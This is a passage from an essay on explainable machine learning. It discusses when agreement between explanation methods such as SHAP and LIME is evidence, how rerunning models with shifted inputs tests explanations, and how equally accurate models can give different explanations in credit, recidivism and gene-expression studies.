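Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply Levins's idea of independent lies to methods for explaining machine-learning systems. They count agreement between methods in favour of an explanation only if the methods have the same goal and each is reliable by itself, meaning that it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Some methods that highlight the important parts of a picture fail this condition, since researchers found that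 they produced very similar pictures for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. Agreement among such methods would be little evidence of what a network had learned.

### Running the system to check

Schuster and Boge argue that consistency is in general the only way to make such explanations more trustworthy, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. But engineers have an advantage over most natural scientists, who can't, for example, repeat a harsh winter without the wolves. The engineers' target is itself a model, which they can run as often as they like. If an explanation treats an applicant's debt as irrelevant, they can resubmit the application without the debt and see whether the result changes.

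Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, ran checks of this kind on systems that predict Californian house prices and red wine quality. They trained 85 systems on each dataset and kept those with errors within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted the inputs to see how the predictions changed. For houses, the input that SHAP or LIME ranked highest affected the prediction more than the lowest-ranked one in 94 percent of cases. For wine, the figures were 74 percent for SHAP and 80 percent for LIME.

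Between 26 and 33 percent of the inputs with very low rankings still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance. With random rankings, 100 percent did. The rankings were therefore informative, but engineers could not assume that a very low-ranked input was irrelevant. Spieker and colleagues point out that every input in these small datasets may matter, in which case any ranking has to put a relevant input last.

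Their check comes close to Sullivan's elimination test, but it shifts inputs instead of removing them, and it doesn't test every combination, which can matter. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a guarantor or a deposit. For an applicant who has both, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both reverses the decision. Ten supposedly irrelevant inputs have 1,023 combinations to test, and thirty have more than a billion. Removing inputs can also create cases unlike any in the training data, such as a house with no rooms, and the system's response to these may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

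Even so, engineers can partly supply the missing rule for weighing explanations by running the system. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it identifies the inputs that best predict the system's outputs. With a measure like this, engineers could discard a poor explanation instead of averaging it with a good one. They would then have less need to compare methods to find out what is relevant. The stronger reason to keep several methods is that users have different questions.

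### Equally accurate systems with different explanations

Engineers can often train many systems that are about equally accurate but give different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five types of system on 24 datasets. Four combined many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, and one was a linear equation. Their average accuracies ranged from 79 to 83 percent. The paper compared their explanations only for cases where all five made the same decision, about 68 percent of the total.

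In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the SHAP rankings of two systems had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based systems and 0.42 between a tree-based system and the linear one. For defendants whom both types of system classified as likely to reoffend, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based system and age in the linear one.

Chance in training can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in random elements such as their starting weights. Networks of similar accuracy could give the same label while their explanations stressed different inputs. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the networks work differently inside.

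If the aim is to explain a particular decision, each system is a separate target and its explanation may be correct for it alone, so these results are not disagreements between models of one target. Thackshanaramana proposes reporting an explanation with confidence only when several systems' explanations agree closely. This could spare users conflicting explanations, and in his tests close agreement predicted that another system's explanation would agree too. But a defendant wants to know why the system that assessed him gave its result, and explanations of other systems can't show that.

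When scientists use the systems to learn about the world, however, equally accurate systems are several models of one target. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 linear systems to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The systems differed in which patients they learned from and how strongly training discouraged large weights. Average accuracy was about 98.4 percent and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strong and weak settings. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 trials with the strong settings and in none with the weak ones.

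Researchers often handle such differences by averaging the explanations and reporting the top 50 genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this over a conventional range of settings, and HMGCS2 appeared in none of their lists. Choosing the genes that recurred most often did not prevent this loss either. In 43 cases, the averaged list combined genes from the two ends of the range more fully than any system the researcher had trained, just as the average of several forecast storm tracks can cross an island that every forecast avoids. Rerunning these systems would show which genes each one relies on, but only experiments on tissue would show which genes matter in a tumour.
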